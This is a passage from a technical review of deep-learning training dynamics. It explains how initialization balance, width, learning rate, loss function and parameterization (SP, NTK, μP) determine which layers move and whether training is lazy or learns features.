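1. The rate of change of η_w a² is 2η_w a (da/dt) = −2η_aη_w a (w·g).
2. The rate of change of η_a‖w‖² is 2η_a w·(dw/dt) = −2η_aη_w a (w·g).

The rates are equal, so the difference

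δ = η_w a² − η_a ‖w‖²

never changes. Kunin and colleagues call a start with δ above zero upstream, because the early layer learns faster, and a start with δ below zero downstream, because the later layer does. At δ = 0 the layers are balanced. Unequal learning rates have the same effect as unequal weights: if a and ‖w‖ both equal 1, setting η_w to 4 and η_a to 1 gives δ = 3, an upstream start.

The student networks of Chizat and colleagues were far from balanced. If a neuron has 100 early weights and one later weight, all with variance τ², the length of its early weight vector is about ten times the size of its later weight, and δ is about −99τ². Raising τ in their experiment therefore both increased the overall scale and made the initialization more strongly downstream.

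### Three starts followed through time

Suppose the input has two uncorrelated coordinates of equal size, both learning rates are 1, and the product a·w has to reach (0, 1). Three networks start with the same product, (0.8, 0.6), which points 53 degrees away from the target. They therefore compute the same initial function and differ only in how they divide the product between the layers. Kunin and colleagues' solution gives each network's weights at every time t, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

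| | Upstream | Balanced | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a and ‖w‖ | 4 and 0.25 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 4 |
| δ | 15.9 | 0 | −15.9 |
| a at t = 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Angle between w and the target at t = 0.25 | 0.8° | 43° | 52.6° |
| The same angle at t = 10 | 0° | 0° | 35° |
| The same angle at t = 40 | 0° | 0° | 6° |
| Distance of a·w from the target at t = 0.25 (0.89 at the start) | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
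| Kernel distance S after training | 0.000005 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

In the upstream network, the early layer turns to the target almost at once, while a never changes by more than 0.05 percent. In the downstream network, a quickly drops from 0.25 to 0.15, which is the best value while w points in the wrong direction, and the error hardly improves. The early layer does eventually turn, but about 250 times more slowly than the later layer moved, and a climbs back to 0.25. In general, the speed of this turn is proportional to 1/|δ|, so a more lopsided start means a longer delay.

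By the end of training, w has moved 89 percent of its own length in all three networks. At t = 1, however, the early layer of the downstream network has moved only 3 percent. A layer may therefore be close to its initialization because it has not trained for long enough.

The kernel distances are perhaps the most surprising part of the table, because the upstream network is lazy even though all the learning happens in its early layer. Its hidden feature w·x comes to respond to a different direction of the input, but its kernel consists almost entirely of the part that depends on a (a² = 16 against ‖w‖² = 0.06), so K stays nearly constant while w turns. In the downstream network, the part that depends on w dominates, so the kernel stays nearly constant at first, while only a moves, and then changes a great deal as w turns. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime.

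From a strongly upstream start, the product a·w follows the path of ordinary linear regression, which in this example is a straight line to the target. From a strongly downstream start, it first grows or shrinks along its original direction and only then changes direction. When there are too few examples to determine a unique solution, the final solution also depends on δ, and a downstream network tends to keep its initial direction.

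### Whether the slow layer has to move

The downstream network had to turn w because a single later weight cannot change the direction of a product. With a second neuron, the later weights can change the direction instead. If one neuron starts with w = (3.2, 2.4) and the other with w = (3.2, −2.4), later weights of about 0.21 and −0.21 give exactly (0, 1), so the early layer can stay at its starting point.

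Kunin and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks with several neurons and outputs. In the limit of extremely downstream starts, training stays lazy throughout if some choice of later weights solves the task with the early weights at their initial values. Otherwise, the early layer has to move eventually. The same holds for upstream starts with the layers' roles reversed. Training is generally lazy at both extremes when the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output. When the hidden layer's width is between those of the input and output, a network that narrows toward the output is lazy only from upstream starts, and one that widens is lazy only from downstream starts.

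Extreme imbalance in either direction makes a wide linear network lazy, so fast feature learning in these networks requires balanced layers. *From Lazy to Rich* reaches compatible conclusions by solving two-layer linear networks where W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equals λ times the identity matrix, with W₁ holding the early weights and W₂ the later ones. A standard random initialization approaches this condition as the network gets wider. Gradient flow preserves the difference between the two matrix products, as it preserves δ.

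With more layers, the imbalance need not run from one end of the network to the other. Consider a chain of three linear layers with one weight each, of sizes 4, 1 and 0.5. The product is 2, and the derivative of the product with respect to each weight is 2 divided by that weight:

| Starting weight | Derivative of the product | Derivative divided by the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
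| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |

With a common learning rate, the smallest weight moves fastest wherever it is in the chain, and relative to their sizes, it moves 64 times as fast as the largest. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squares of any two weights. For deep linear networks with many units per layer, Kunin and colleagues find that training in the balanced limit selects a compromise between the solution with the smallest norm and one that preserves the initial direction. The trade-off depends on the depth.

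Real training does not conserve δ exactly because, as Kunin and colleagues point out, it takes finite steps and sampling examples adds noise. Weight decay also breaks the conservation law. If it shrinks both layers at the same rate, then a², ‖w‖² and the difference between them all shrink by the same factor. With weight decay, a network that starts far from balance therefore drifts toward it, and over a long run the initial imbalance may matter less than the formulas suggest.

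### Why ReLU networks behave differently

In a linear network, turning an early weight vector changes only the direction that its neuron responds to. In a ReLU network, it also changes which inputs activate the neuron. A neuron with early weights w is active for inputs on one side of the boundary w·x = 0, and its gradient is zero on the other side. When w turns, the boundary turns too, so the NTK can change even if the sizes of all the weights stay nearly the same.

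Kunin and colleagues show that each hidden neuron of a two-layer ReLU network has its own conserved δ, with the same formula as before. A strongly downstream neuron keeps its direction, and therefore its boundary. Only the strength of its contribution changes, and the network stays lazy if it has enough neurons to fit the data this way. A strongly upstream neuron turns at a speed proportional to δ divided by the size of the product a·w, so it turns faster when the network's initial function is smaller. Upstream starts, which made linear networks lazy, can therefore produce very fast feature learning in ReLU networks.

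Another teacher–student experiment tested this by controlling the overall and relative scales separately. In one comparison, all students had 50 neurons, two-dimensional inputs and the same small overall scale. The upstream students started with later weights of size 1 and early weight vectors of length 0.01, and the downstream students started with the reverse. The upstream neurons lined up closely with the teacher's three directions, while the downstream neurons did not line up at all. In the 100-dimensional version, averaged over 16 random repetitions per setting, upstream students with a small overall scale had the lowest test error.

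Total weight change can be a misleading measure of learning. In this experiment, the networks that learned features fastest were the ones whose weights moved the least overall. These small upstream networks changed many of their activation patterns (which neurons are on for which inputs) with little weight movement. Small downstream networks needed large weight movements late in training to fit the data.

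This theory covers networks with a single hidden layer. In a deeper ReLU network, a change in one layer's activation pattern affects every later layer, and Kunin and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to extending their results.

### Early filters in convolutional networks

The evidence for deeper networks comes from experiments in which the first layer's starting weights were divided by a factor c. Values of c above 1 make the initialization upstream and speed up the first layer relative to the rest, and values below 1 do the opposite.

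In one experiment, Kunin and colleagues trained a small residual network (a convolutional design whose shortcuts let signals skip layers) on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They enlarged the filters from 3 × 3 pixels to 15 × 15 to make their patterns visible, and switched off weight decay because it might have confused the result. After training, they measured the roughness of each of the 64 first-layer filters by scaling it to a standard size and applying a Laplacian, an operation that gives large values where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The edge detectors that image networks often learn are smoother than random filters.

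Networks whose first-layer filters started small learned much smoother filters, and those whose filters started large kept rougher ones. (One caption in the paper defines the scaling factor the opposite way, but it also attributes the smoother filters to small starting weights.) All the networks reached similar accuracy on training and test images.

The experiment is useful because it deliberately varies the starting size instead of comparing layers that differ in many ways. It supports the view that the size of the early weights affects how far the early layer gets in learning recognisable patterns. The similar accuracies suggest that the later layers could compensate when the early layer learned less. But smoothness is only an indirect sign of change, and Kunin and colleagues did not report how far each layer's weights or features moved. Their filters, at 15 × 15 pixels, were also far larger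 than usual.

If batch normalization follows the first layer, the size of a filter's weights affects only how fast the filter's direction changes, so starting with small weights acts like a higher learning rate for those filters early in training.

A second convolutional experiment, using a small handwritten-digit network called LeNet-5, avoided this complication. Kunin and colleagues divided the first layer's weights by c and multiplied the last layer's by c, which left the initial function unchanged. Changing c could strengthen or weaken the NTK's early movement. As in the two-layer theory, that movement accompanied changes in activation patterns more than large changes in the weights.

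They found that upstream starts helped in two other settings. A network with three hidden layers needed fewer examples to learn an artificial task with nested features, and a one-layer transformer generalized sooner on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock). In the transformer, they shrank only the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols, which made up less than 6 percent of the weights.

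### Layers in different regimes

A phase diagram of water shows which combinations of temperature and pressure give ice, liquid or steam. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, drew a similar map of training behaviour. Suppose that the later weights start with typical size A and the early weights with size B, and that the network divides its output by D. For a network of width n, the two coordinates γ and γ′ come from

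AB/D = n^(−γ) and A/B = n^(−γ′)

A larger γ makes the overall scale smaller, and a larger γ′ makes the later weights smaller relative to the early ones. Luo and colleagues then study the early weights' relative distance from initialization as n goes to infinity. This distance goes to zero in the linear regime, grows without limit in the condensed regime, and stays finite on the boundary between them, which they call the critical regime.

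They locate the boundary with a rough argument about how large an output the network can produce:

1. If all n neurons work together at their starting size, they can produce an output of about nAB/D = n^(1−γ). When γ is below 1 this is more than enough for a target of size 1, so tiny relative changes in both layers will do.
2. When γ is above 1, the starting weights are too small and something has to grow. If the later weights are much smaller than the early ones, they grow first, and they can reach nearly size B before the early weights move appreciably.
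3. At that point the output can be about nB²/D = n^(1−γ+γ′). This suffices if γ′ is greater than γ − 1. If it is less, the early weights have to grow as well, and the network is in the condensed regime.

Luo and colleagues prove that the early weights behave as the argument predicts on either side of the boundary. They also trained networks with 1,000 to 40,000 hidden neurons on four data points, and even wider ones on handwritten digits. In both cases, the measured boundary was close to the predicted one. Deep inside the condensed regime, the active neurons clustered around a few directions, much as those of the small upstream students did.

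The region where γ is at least 1 and γ′ exceeds γ − 1 is the most relevant to early and later layers. There the early weights hardly change, but Luo and colleagues note that the later weights can change a lot relative to their starting size. For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons with early weights of size 1, later weights of size one millionth and no division of the output, which makes γ and γ′ both 1.5. To reach a target of size 1, the later weights must grow to about one ten-thousandth, a hundredfold increase. Meanwhile, each early weight vector moves by only about one part in a hundred million, because its gradient is proportional to the tiny later weight.

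One layer's weights can therefore change a lot while another's in the same network barely change. The whole network still stays close to its linearization, because its output is exactly linear in the later weights when the early ones are fixed. In the example, the early layer's part of the NTK grows about ten-thousandfold as the later weights grow, but it remains around a hundred-millionth of the total, so the kernel barely changes. A hundredfold change in the later layer therefore doesn't show that the network has left the lazy regime.

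Kunin and colleagues point out that their finite-width results agree with this map. Training is always lazy when the overall scale is large, and it is also lazy at a small scale if the early weights are sufficiently larger than the later ones. Both maps describe networks with one hidden layer under gradient flow, so neither shows how a middle layer behaves when the layers on both sides are also moving.

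### How label noise can end lazy training

The starting size of the weights does not always determine whether training stays lazy. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a wide two-layer linear network with a standard initialization that normally keeps training lazy. Each step trains the network on one random example, with either +σ or −σ added at random to its label. This noise gradually shrinks the early weights and moves the network out of the lazy regime.

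The conserved quantity δ = a² − ‖w‖² helps explain how. Each neuron starts strongly downstream, with an early weight vector w of length about 1 and a later weight a close to zero. Suppose a noisy label moves a from 0 to 0.01. The early weights hardly change, because their gradient is proportional to a. This finite jump does not conserve δ, which rises by 0.0001. Small steps then correct the resulting error by bringing a back to zero, while conserving δ at its new value. Since a² falls by 0.0001, ‖w‖² must fall by the same amount.

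One such kick makes little difference, but the noise never stops, even after the network has fitted the true labels. The exact change in δ in a single step with learning rate η and error e on an example x is

η²e² ((w·x)² − a²‖x‖²)

The terms proportional to η cancel, as they did under gradient flow, leaving only the squared terms. Because a is small, the change is almost always positive and moves the neuron from its downstream start toward balance. Zhang and colleagues describe the mechanism as an oscillation of the second layer that gradually shrinks the first.

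They prove that, with high probability, every neuron's early weights leave the lazy regime after a number of steps proportional to √(log n)/(σ²η²√n), where n is the width. Stronger noise (σ) and larger steps (η) both shorten this time. However, their definition of leaving is fairly weak, requiring only that the weight vector move by more than 1/√n. For 10,000 neurons, that is 1 percent of the vector's initial length, and moving that far does not by itself imply a large change in the kernel.

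A second part of the theory assumes that the weights of both layers have become very small. The early weights then turn quickly toward the correct solution and grow again, as they would from a small balanced start. Zhang and colleagues analyse this phase with ordinary gradient descent and no label noise. Their proof that the early weights become this small applies to a simplified process in which the later weights jump at random between three values. Their simulations of the full model show the whole sequence, from a lazy start through shrinking to alignment, but no single theorem covers it.

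They also trained WideResNets, which are residual networks with extra channels, on 64 CIFAR-10 images. Without label noise, the loss curves stayed close to those of the linearized network. With label noise, the curves moved away from the linearized ones, and the norm of the first layer's weights fell noticeably. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that computes each gradient at slightly perturbed weights, also moved the curves away. An experiment on so few images is limited evidence about ordinary training, and the loss curves do not show which layers' features changed. But the first layer's norm fell as the theory predicts, even though the network was much deeper than those the theory covers.

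## How width and learning rate decide which layers move

Most people who train networks initialize every layer by the same rule and use one learning rate throughout. The layers still move by very different amounts because they have different shapes. In a wide network, the input layer turns a fixed number of values into n features, the hidden layers turn n features into n others, and the output layer turns n features into a few predictions.

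A parameterization is a rule for how starting weights, multipliers and learning rates depend on a network's shape. The standard parameterization (SP) sets the variance of each layer's starting weights to one over the layer's number of inputs, and uses a single learning rate. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) describes SP as still dominant in practice.

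### One gradient step in a wide network

Suppose a fully connected network has d inputs, several hidden layers of n units each and a single output, where n is much larger than d. It takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, on one example with an error of about 1. We measure the relative change in each weight matrix as the Frobenius norm of the change divided by that of the starting weights. We leave out constants that don't depend on n, including d.

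Each layer's update is η times the error times δzᵀ. Here z is the layer's input, and δ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the layer's sums before the nonlinearity. The size of the update is therefore about η‖δ‖‖z‖, and three quantities settle the matter:

1. **Starting weights.** A hidden matrix has n² entries of typical size 1/√n, which gives it a size of √n. The input matrix has nd entries of typical size 1/√d, and its size is also √n. The n output weights have typical size 1/√n, so their combined size is only 1.
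2. **The layer's input z.** Each hidden feature is of order 1, so the hidden and output layers receive vectors of length √n. The length of the data vector does not depend on n.
3. **The backward signal δ.** In the last hidden layer, δ is essentially the vector of output weights, which has length 1. Going back through a random hidden matrix leaves the length about the same, so δ has a length of about 1 in every layer.

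| | Input layer | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the starting weights | √n | √n | 1 |
| Size of the update | η | η√n | η√n |
| Relative weight change | η/√n | η | η√n |
| Relative change in the layer's output from its own update | η/√n | η√n | ηn |

The last row shows the relative size of the effective update, the part of a layer's feature change that comes from its own weights. In the hidden and output layers, it is larger than the weight change because the update points exactly along the layer's input.

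With width n = 1024 and learning rate η = 1/√n = 1/32, the relative weight change is about 0.1 percent in the input layer, 3 percent in each hidden layer and 100 percent in the output layer. It grows by a factor of √n from the input layer to the hidden layers, and by the same factor from the hidden layers to the output layer.

The constants can matter at this width. If the pixel values have typical size 1, the data vector has length √d, and the input layer's relative weight change is η√(d/n). A CIFAR-10 photograph has d = 3,072 values, so the change is 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, which is more than in the hidden layers. The input layer of a fully connected network moves less than the hidden layers only if the network's width n is greater than the number of input values d. The derivation still shows that, for a given d, the input layer moves less relative to the hidden layers as n grows.

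### The same order at a smaller learning rate

Now let η = 1/n. Every entry in the table shrinks by the same factor of √n, so the order of the layers stays the same:

| n = 1024, constants left out | Input layer | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change, η = 1/√n | 0.1% | 3% | 100% |
| Weight change, η = 1/n | 0.003% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Own effect on the layer's output, η = 1/√n | 0.1% | 100% | 3,200% |
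| Own effect on the layer's output, η = 1/n | 0.003% | 3% | 100% |

At a learning rate of η = 1/√n, one step changes the hidden layers' features by an amount comparable to the features themselves, at any width n. At η = 1/n, the relative change is 1/√n, which goes to zero as the network gets wider. The prediction still changes by about 1, so a wide network trained at this rate learns lazily, with little change in its hidden features.

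Early layers can therefore move least and later layers most whether a network is lazy or its hidden layers learn features quickly, so you cannot tell which regime a network is in from this ordering alone.

### Hidden layers that move least

The NTK parameterization, which Jacot and colleagues used for their proof, changes the order but not the regime. Every trainable weight starts with a typical size of 1, and the network divides each layer's sums by the square root of the number of inputs to that layer. The network initially computes the same function as in SP, but gradient descent updates it differently.

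The division also applies to the gradients. In a hidden layer, the gradient has size (1/√n) × 1 × √n = 1, and the same calculation gives a size of about 1 for the input and output layers. All the updates are then equally large, so a layer's relative change depends only on its number of weights. A hidden matrix has n² weights of size 1, which gives it a total size of n. The input and output matrices each have a number of weights proportional to n, which gives them a total size of about √n. With a learning rate that does not depend on width, the relative change is 1/√n in the input and output layers and 1/n in the hidden layers. At n = 1024, the input and output layers change by 3 percent and the hidden layers by 0.1 percent.

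Lee and colleagues measured this pattern over a complete run of 131,072 steps in the handwritten-digit networks they also used to track the NTK. As the width n increased, the relative change fell as 1/√n for the input and output weights and as 1/n for the weights between hidden layers. They give the same reason, that the numbers of inputs and outputs do not grow with the width.

Relative to their size, the input layer's weights move √n times as far as a hidden layer's, but each layer's own update changes its features by the same relative amount, about 1/√n. *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (2025) gives the same exponent for feature change in the NTK parameterization.

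Lee and colleagues show that a network in SP with a learning rate proportional to 1/n trains exactly like one in the NTK parameterization whose layers have learning rates proportional to their numbers of inputs. The hidden and output layers have n inputs each, so their learning rates stay equal. The input layer has only d inputs, so its learning rate is d/n times that of the others, and the layer barely moves in a very wide network. Two lazy networks that differ only in the input layer's learning rate can therefore differ in whether that layer moves more or less than the next one.

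### Lazy or unstable

Until recently, the theory of wide networks seemed to allow only two outcomes under SP, and neither resembled practice. The output layer's update changes the prediction by about ηn. If η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, this change grows without limit as the network gets wider. If η shrinks as 1/n or faster, the prediction stays bounded, but feature learning vanishes in every hidden layer.

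Real networks in SP learn features and train stably. In experiments by Haas and colleagues, the best learning rate often fell only as about 1/√n. At n = 1024, this is 32 times as large as 1/n if the constants are equal. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* suggests that the gap may come from the finite width of real networks and from step sizes beyond the theory's conservative limits. Haas and colleagues tested two explanations of this kind and found both insufficient.

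One possibility was that updates stop lining up with the features they act on. The output would then change by η√n per step instead of ηn, so a learning rate of 1/√n would be safe. Everett and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that this might happen. But when Haas and colleagues measured alignment in a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, it hardly depended on width.

The other candidate was the catapult effect, in which the loss first rises and the network then settles in a flatter region where large steps are stable. Haas and colleagues analysed this effect in a two-layer linear network with squared loss. In their simulations with SP, the largest stable learning rate still fell as 1/n.

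### Why the loss function matters

Their own explanation is the loss function. Most of the theory uses the squared loss, but classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy. A network of this kind produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For either loss, the signal that training sends back from the output is an error:

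- for the squared loss, f − y, the logits minus the targets
- for cross-entropy, softmax(f) − y, the probabilities minus the targets

The first error can grow without limit, while no entry of the second can exceed 1 in size.

Suppose n = 1024 and η = 1/32, and consider only the output layer. An error of 1 moves the output by ηn = 32. With the squared loss, the error is now about 32, so the next step moves the output by about 32 × 32 = 1,024, the one after that by about 32,768, and training fails. With cross-entropy, a correct logit that is ahead by 32 gives a probability of almost exactly 1, so the error on that example nearly disappears and the next step on it does almost nothing. On an example that the network gets wrong, the error is still at most 1, so the logits move by about 32 again, not 1,024.

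Haas and colleagues call this state controlled divergence. The logits grow with width, but the loss, the gradients and the hidden features remain stable. With η proportional to n^(−α), they distinguish three ranges under cross-entropy:

| Learning rate | Logits | Change in input-layer features | Change in hidden-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| α ≥ 1 | Stable | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| ½ ≤ α < 1 | Grow as n^(1−α) | n^(−½−α), vanishes | n^(½−α), constant at α = ½ |
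| α < ½ | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |

Under the squared loss there is no middle range, and any α below 1 leads to divergence.

The limit at α = ½ comes from the hidden layers. Their effective update relative to the features is η√n, which grows without bound as n increases if η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. This growth also multiplies from layer to layer. With a constant learning rate of 1 and n = 1024, the first layer of weights between hidden layers would change its output about 32-fold and the next about 1,000-fold. Cross-entropy limits the error at the output but doesn't prevent this growth inside the network.

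At exactly α = ½, the hidden layers learn features at a rate that does not depend on width, while the change in the input layer's features shrinks as 1/n. These are the exponents in the one-step table. Haas and colleagues derive them for a fixed number of steps of plain gradient descent, with one example per step, in networks with at least two hidden layers and a smooth approximation of ReLU. They give a scaling argument, but not a full proof, for the instability below α = ½.

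The input layer falls behind the hidden layers because they share a learning rate. To change its features by a constant proportion, it would need η to grow as √n, but the hidden layers become unstable at much smaller learning rates. A network with only one hidden layer has no weights between hidden layers, so the limit on the learning rate is higher. With cross-entropy loss, the learning rate then doesn't have to fall as width grows, and the input layer learns features at any width from the second step onward, because the output weights have grown large enough to pass back a larger gradient.

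### Tests on photographs and artificial data

To check the exponents, Haas and colleagues trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and plain gradient descent. They set the learning rate to 0.0001 at width 256 and reduced it as 1/√n as the width n increased. The effective update fell as 1/n in the input layer, stayed constant in the hidden layer and grew as √n in the output layer. This pattern was already accurate below width 512, but the total change in features showed the predicted scaling only from a width of about 4,000. In narrower networks, the input layer still learned, and its changes carried over into the layers above.

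This is good evidence for the exponents, but the learning rate was very small. The best rate at width 256 was 0.03, 300 times as large. When they used 0.03 at every width, the input layer kept learning at moderate widths, and after ten steps the scaling of the updates became visible only from a width of about 2,000. This is probably partly because each photograph has 3,072 values, and the input layer loses its advantage only when n exceeds d. Input-layer learning vanishes in the infinite-width limit, but a well-tuned network of ordinary width may be far from that limit.

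The best learning rates indirectly support the theory. In fully connected networks with eight or ten layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the largest stable rate fell as 1/√n, as the theory requires, and the best rate was often close to the largest stable one. Shallower networks tolerated larger rates, apparently because they could recover from early instability by switching off many of their units. With the squared loss, both the largest stable rate and the best rate fell as 1/n.

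Haas and colleagues also found that eight-layer networks trained with plain gradient descent in SP were much more accurate with cross-entropy than with the squared loss, on both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Under μP, where every layer learns at any width, the difference was small and slightly favoured the squared loss. These results fit the explanation that cross-entropy helps in SP by allowing learning rates large enough for feature learning.

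A test with artificial data shows that a network can generalize worse when its first layer stops learning. Each input had 100 coordinates, but its label depended on only two of them, so a network had to turn its input weights toward those two to predict well. At large widths, only networks with one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss generalized well. With a second hidden layer, the stability limit forced the learning rate down, and wider networks did worse on new data. Input-layer learning seems to matter less for photographs. In deep networks trained on them, the best learning rate was still the one that suited the hidden layers, even though the input layer stopped learning.

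### Adam and transformers

Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step. These changes add up across a unit's incoming weights, altering its weighted sum by about ηd in the input layer, where d is the input dimension, and by about ηn in a hidden layer, where n is the width. Hidden layers therefore learn at a rate independent of width when η is proportional to 1/n, but the change in the input layer then shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

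Input weights start at a size that does not depend on n, and hidden and output weights start at 1/√n. A step of η = 1/n therefore changes input weights by about 1/n of their initial size, and hidden and output weights by about 1/√n of theirs. At n = 1024, these changes are about 0.1 percent and 3 percent. Unlike in plain gradient descent, the relative change does not increase from the hidden layers to the output.

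An experiment by Haas and colleagues shows that different layers can need different learning rates. In three-layer networks trained with Adam on CIFAR-10, the best rate fell with width n as 1/√n, more slowly than hidden-layer stability would suggest. When they froze the input layer at its random starting weights, the best rate fell as 1/n. The larger rate had evidently helped by keeping the input layer learning. In deeper networks, which have more hidden layers to keep stable, the best rate fell as about 1/n even when the input layer was trained.

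Their transformers had six blocks, widths n from 256 to 4,096, and up to 1.4 billion weights. With plain gradient descent, both the best and the largest stable learning rates fell as 1/√n. With Adam and a learning rate proportional to 1/n, the effective updates of the hidden and output layers did not depend on width, as predicted. Effective updates shrank in proportion to 1/n in the embedding layer, which assigns a vector to each word or word fragment, and in the adjustable scale factors of the normalization layers. Both behave like input layers because each of their weights acts on a signal whose size does not grow with n.

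The output of the last normalization layer kept changing by an amount that did not depend on width, although the layer's own weights had almost no effect in the widest models. The changes came from earlier layers, so feature change can be a misleading measure of how much a layer's own weights contribute.

These parts also influenced the best learning rate. With adjustable scale factors in the normalization layers, the best rate under Adam fell roughly as 1/√n. With the factors fixed at their starting values, it fell faster, closer to 1/n. The logits did not grow with width as the theory for very wide networks predicts. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary being much larger than the models' width.

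### How μP restores the balance

The imbalance comes from giving layers of different shapes the same learning rate, so the remedy is to give them different rates. Yang and colleagues propose that in every layer, the starting weights and each update should both have a spectral norm proportional to √(outputs/inputs). The largest effect an update can have on an input is then comparable to the largest effect of the weights, so the features change by a constant proportion.

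For plain gradient descent, μP meets the condition with two changes to SP. The output weights start at a typical size of 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the learning rates become ηn for the input layer, η for the hidden layers and η/n for the output layer. The one-step calculation shows why these rates work:

1. The vector of output weights now has length 1/√n, and so does the backward signal δ in every layer below.
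2. A hidden layer's update has size η × (1/√n) × √n = η. Acting on an input of length √n, it changes the layer's output by η√n, which is a fraction η of the output's length.
3. The input layer's update has size ηn × (1/√n) = η√n, since its input has constant length. This also changes the layer's output by a fraction η.
4. The output layer's update changes the prediction by (η/n) × n = η.

Adam already corrects for the size of the gradient, so when using it, Haas and colleagues only divide η by each layer's number of inputs to set that layer's learning rate.

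Balanced feature learning does not mean balanced weight change. From the sizes above, the relative weight change under μP is η at the input, η/√n in the hidden layers and η at the output. *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* gives matching figures for the hidden weights, which start at about 1/√n and change by about 1/n. With n = 1024, and with η = 1 for μP and the NTK parameterization, the four cases compare as follows:

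| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights | Features at large width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP, η = 1/n | 0.003% | 0.1% | 3% | Stop changing |
| SP, η = 1/√n | 0.1% | 3% | 100% | Change in hidden layers only |
| NTK parameterization | 3% | 0.1% | 3% | Stop changing |
| μP | 100% | 3% | 100% | Change in every layer |

SP produces a rise from input to output whether it is lazy or learns features, and the other two parameterizations both produce a dip in the middle, though only one of them is lazy. The regimes differ in how the hidden layers' weight change scales with width n. It falls as 1/n when the features stop changing and as 1/√n when they keep changing. A researcher could look for this difference by training the same network at several widths, but not by measuring each layer at a single width.

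μP guarantees only that feature change in each layer is independent of width. The constant can still differ between layers, so an early layer may change less than a later one at every width. The guarantee also concerns the scaling of each step, and a long training run may weaken its practical benefits. One of those benefits is learning-rate transfer, which means that the best rate for a small network also suits a wide one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves it for deep linear networks. At any given training step, the best rate settles at a constant above zero as the width grows under μP, and drifts toward zero in SP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent findings that transfer works mainly early in training and needs adjustments to weight decay to last longer.

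Layer-specific learning rates can restore the balance between the input and hidden layers without smaller output weights. Everett and colleagues recommended a hybrid for Adam that initializes the weights as in SP but gives each layer its μP learning rate. Haas and colleagues found that each layer's own update then stayed effective as width grew, but the logits still grew with width, which small output weights would prevent. On image data, the best learning rate after one pass through the data was lower for wider networks.

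### What might carry over to convolutional networks

There are three kinds of layer in the derivations, and all hidden layers are of the same kind. So in SP, the second layer of a twenty-layer network should show the same relative weight change as the fifteenth, up to constants. If weight change rises steadily through the middle of a convolutional network, the cause must be something outside these formulas, such as depth or the growing number of channels.

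Applying the formulas to convolutional networks is an inference, because Haas and colleagues tested fully connected networks and transformers. They point out that convolutional weights also act linearly on incoming features, so the split into effective and propagating updates still holds, but the sizes of the two parts could differ. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) gives some support for width theory in this setting. It notes that the infinite-width limit with feature learning describes wide convolutional networks well on simple tasks like CIFAR-10, though the limit overestimates their performance when the dataset is large relative to the model.

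*Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) applies the idea of a maximal-update learning rate to convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The experiments used plain gradient descent and tested 40 learning rates to find the single network-wide rate with the best validation accuracy, so they do not show how the change was divided between layers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a criterion of this type fixes the average one-step change over all layers but lets layers of different kinds change by different amounts. A network could therefore meet the criterion even if an early layer changed much less than the average.

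The derivation also leaves out the growth in channels toward the output, but the one-step calculation extends to fully connected layers of unequal width. In SP, a layer's relative weight change is about η√(inputs/outputs), and its own relative effect on its features is about η × inputs/√outputs:

| Layer | Relative weight change | Own effect on features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 inputs, 64 outputs | η | 8η |
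| 64 inputs, 128 outputs | 0.7η | 6η |
| 512 inputs, 512 outputs | η | 23η |

Relative weight change therefore does not rise with width, and it even dips slightly in the layers where the width doubles. But for the same relative change in weights, the features of the 512-unit layer change almost three times as much as those of the 64-unit layer. This is consistent with the correspondence that Lee and colleagues found, in which SP gives the wider layer eight times the learning rate in terms of the NTK parameterization. If this carries over to channels, later layers could be further from the lazy regime than early ones without the Frobenius norm showing it.

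The first convolutional layer is a special case because it has few inputs. A 3 × 3 filter has 27 inputs on a colour image, compared with 576 on 64 channels. By the square-root rule, the relative weight change in a first layer with 64 channels would be about a fifth of that in the next layer. An ordinary convolutional network therefore meets the condition that the input be small compared with the width, which fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 don't meet at moderate widths.

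Weight sharing has the opposite effect. A filter acts at every position in the image, and its gradient is the sum of the contributions from all positions. For a backward signal of a given total size, the gradient is larger when the contributions are identical than when they are unrelated, by a factor of the square root of the number of positions. This factor is 32 for a 32 × 32 map near the input and 4 for a 4 × 4 map near the output. Real contributions are presumably somewhere between unrelated and identical, and how similar they are determines whether the early layers' larger maps make up for their smaller number of inputs.

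## How depth changes which layers move

The width formulas treat all hidden layers alike, so they can't explain why weight change rises steadily through the middle of a network. Depth could explain it, because the training signal starts at the output and passes backward through every later layer before it reaches an early one.

### Gradients that shrink or grow on the way back

If each layer multiplies the squared length of δ, the backward signal in the width formulas, by χ, then the length of δ changes by a factor of χ^(k/2) between the output and a layer k steps below it.

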